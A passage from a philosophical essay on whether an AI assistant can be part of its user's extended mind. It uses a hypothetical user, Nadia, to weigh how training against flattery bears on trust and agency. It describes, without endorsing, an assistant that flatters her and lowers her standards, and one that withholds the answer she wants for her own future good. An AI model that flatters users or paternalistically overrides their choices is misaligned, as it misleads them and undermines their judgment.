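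On the distorting-extension view, the assistant would still be part of Nadia's mind after the change in training, but the change would affect how well that part works, as when someone learns to correct their own wishful thinking. If the training went wrong, the result could be worse than ordinary flattery. An assistant that makes Nadia too confident about one café leaves her able to recognize the mistake when the money runs out, but one that also lowers her standards weakens her ability to recognize mistakes at all. People can do this to themselves, for example by deciding after each failure that success never mattered, so a defender of this view would regard it as a familiar fault in a new part of the mind.

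Those who exclude the assistant from the mind would disagree about how well hindsight training answers their objections. Successful training would best answer the objection about unearned trust, because users would be relying on a source that had become more reliable. A full answer would also require Nadia's trust to fall if the assistant got worse, which training can't guarantee. The redundancy objection would weaken too, since a frank answer about the rent adds something to what she already thinks. But the objection about agency might become stronger. If the assistant withheld the answer she wanted tonight because of what she would want next year, it would be acting more like a guardian than a notebook.

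Better training could make an assistant less suitable as an extension of the user's mind. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the objective version less than the default, and people who receive an unwelcome answer have more reason to check it. If Nadia starts to question her assistant's verdicts, she will accept them less automatically than she did when it flattered her. Because the original trust-and-glue conditions require automatic acceptance, the assistant would then be a weaker candidate for being part of her mind, even though it had become a better adviser.
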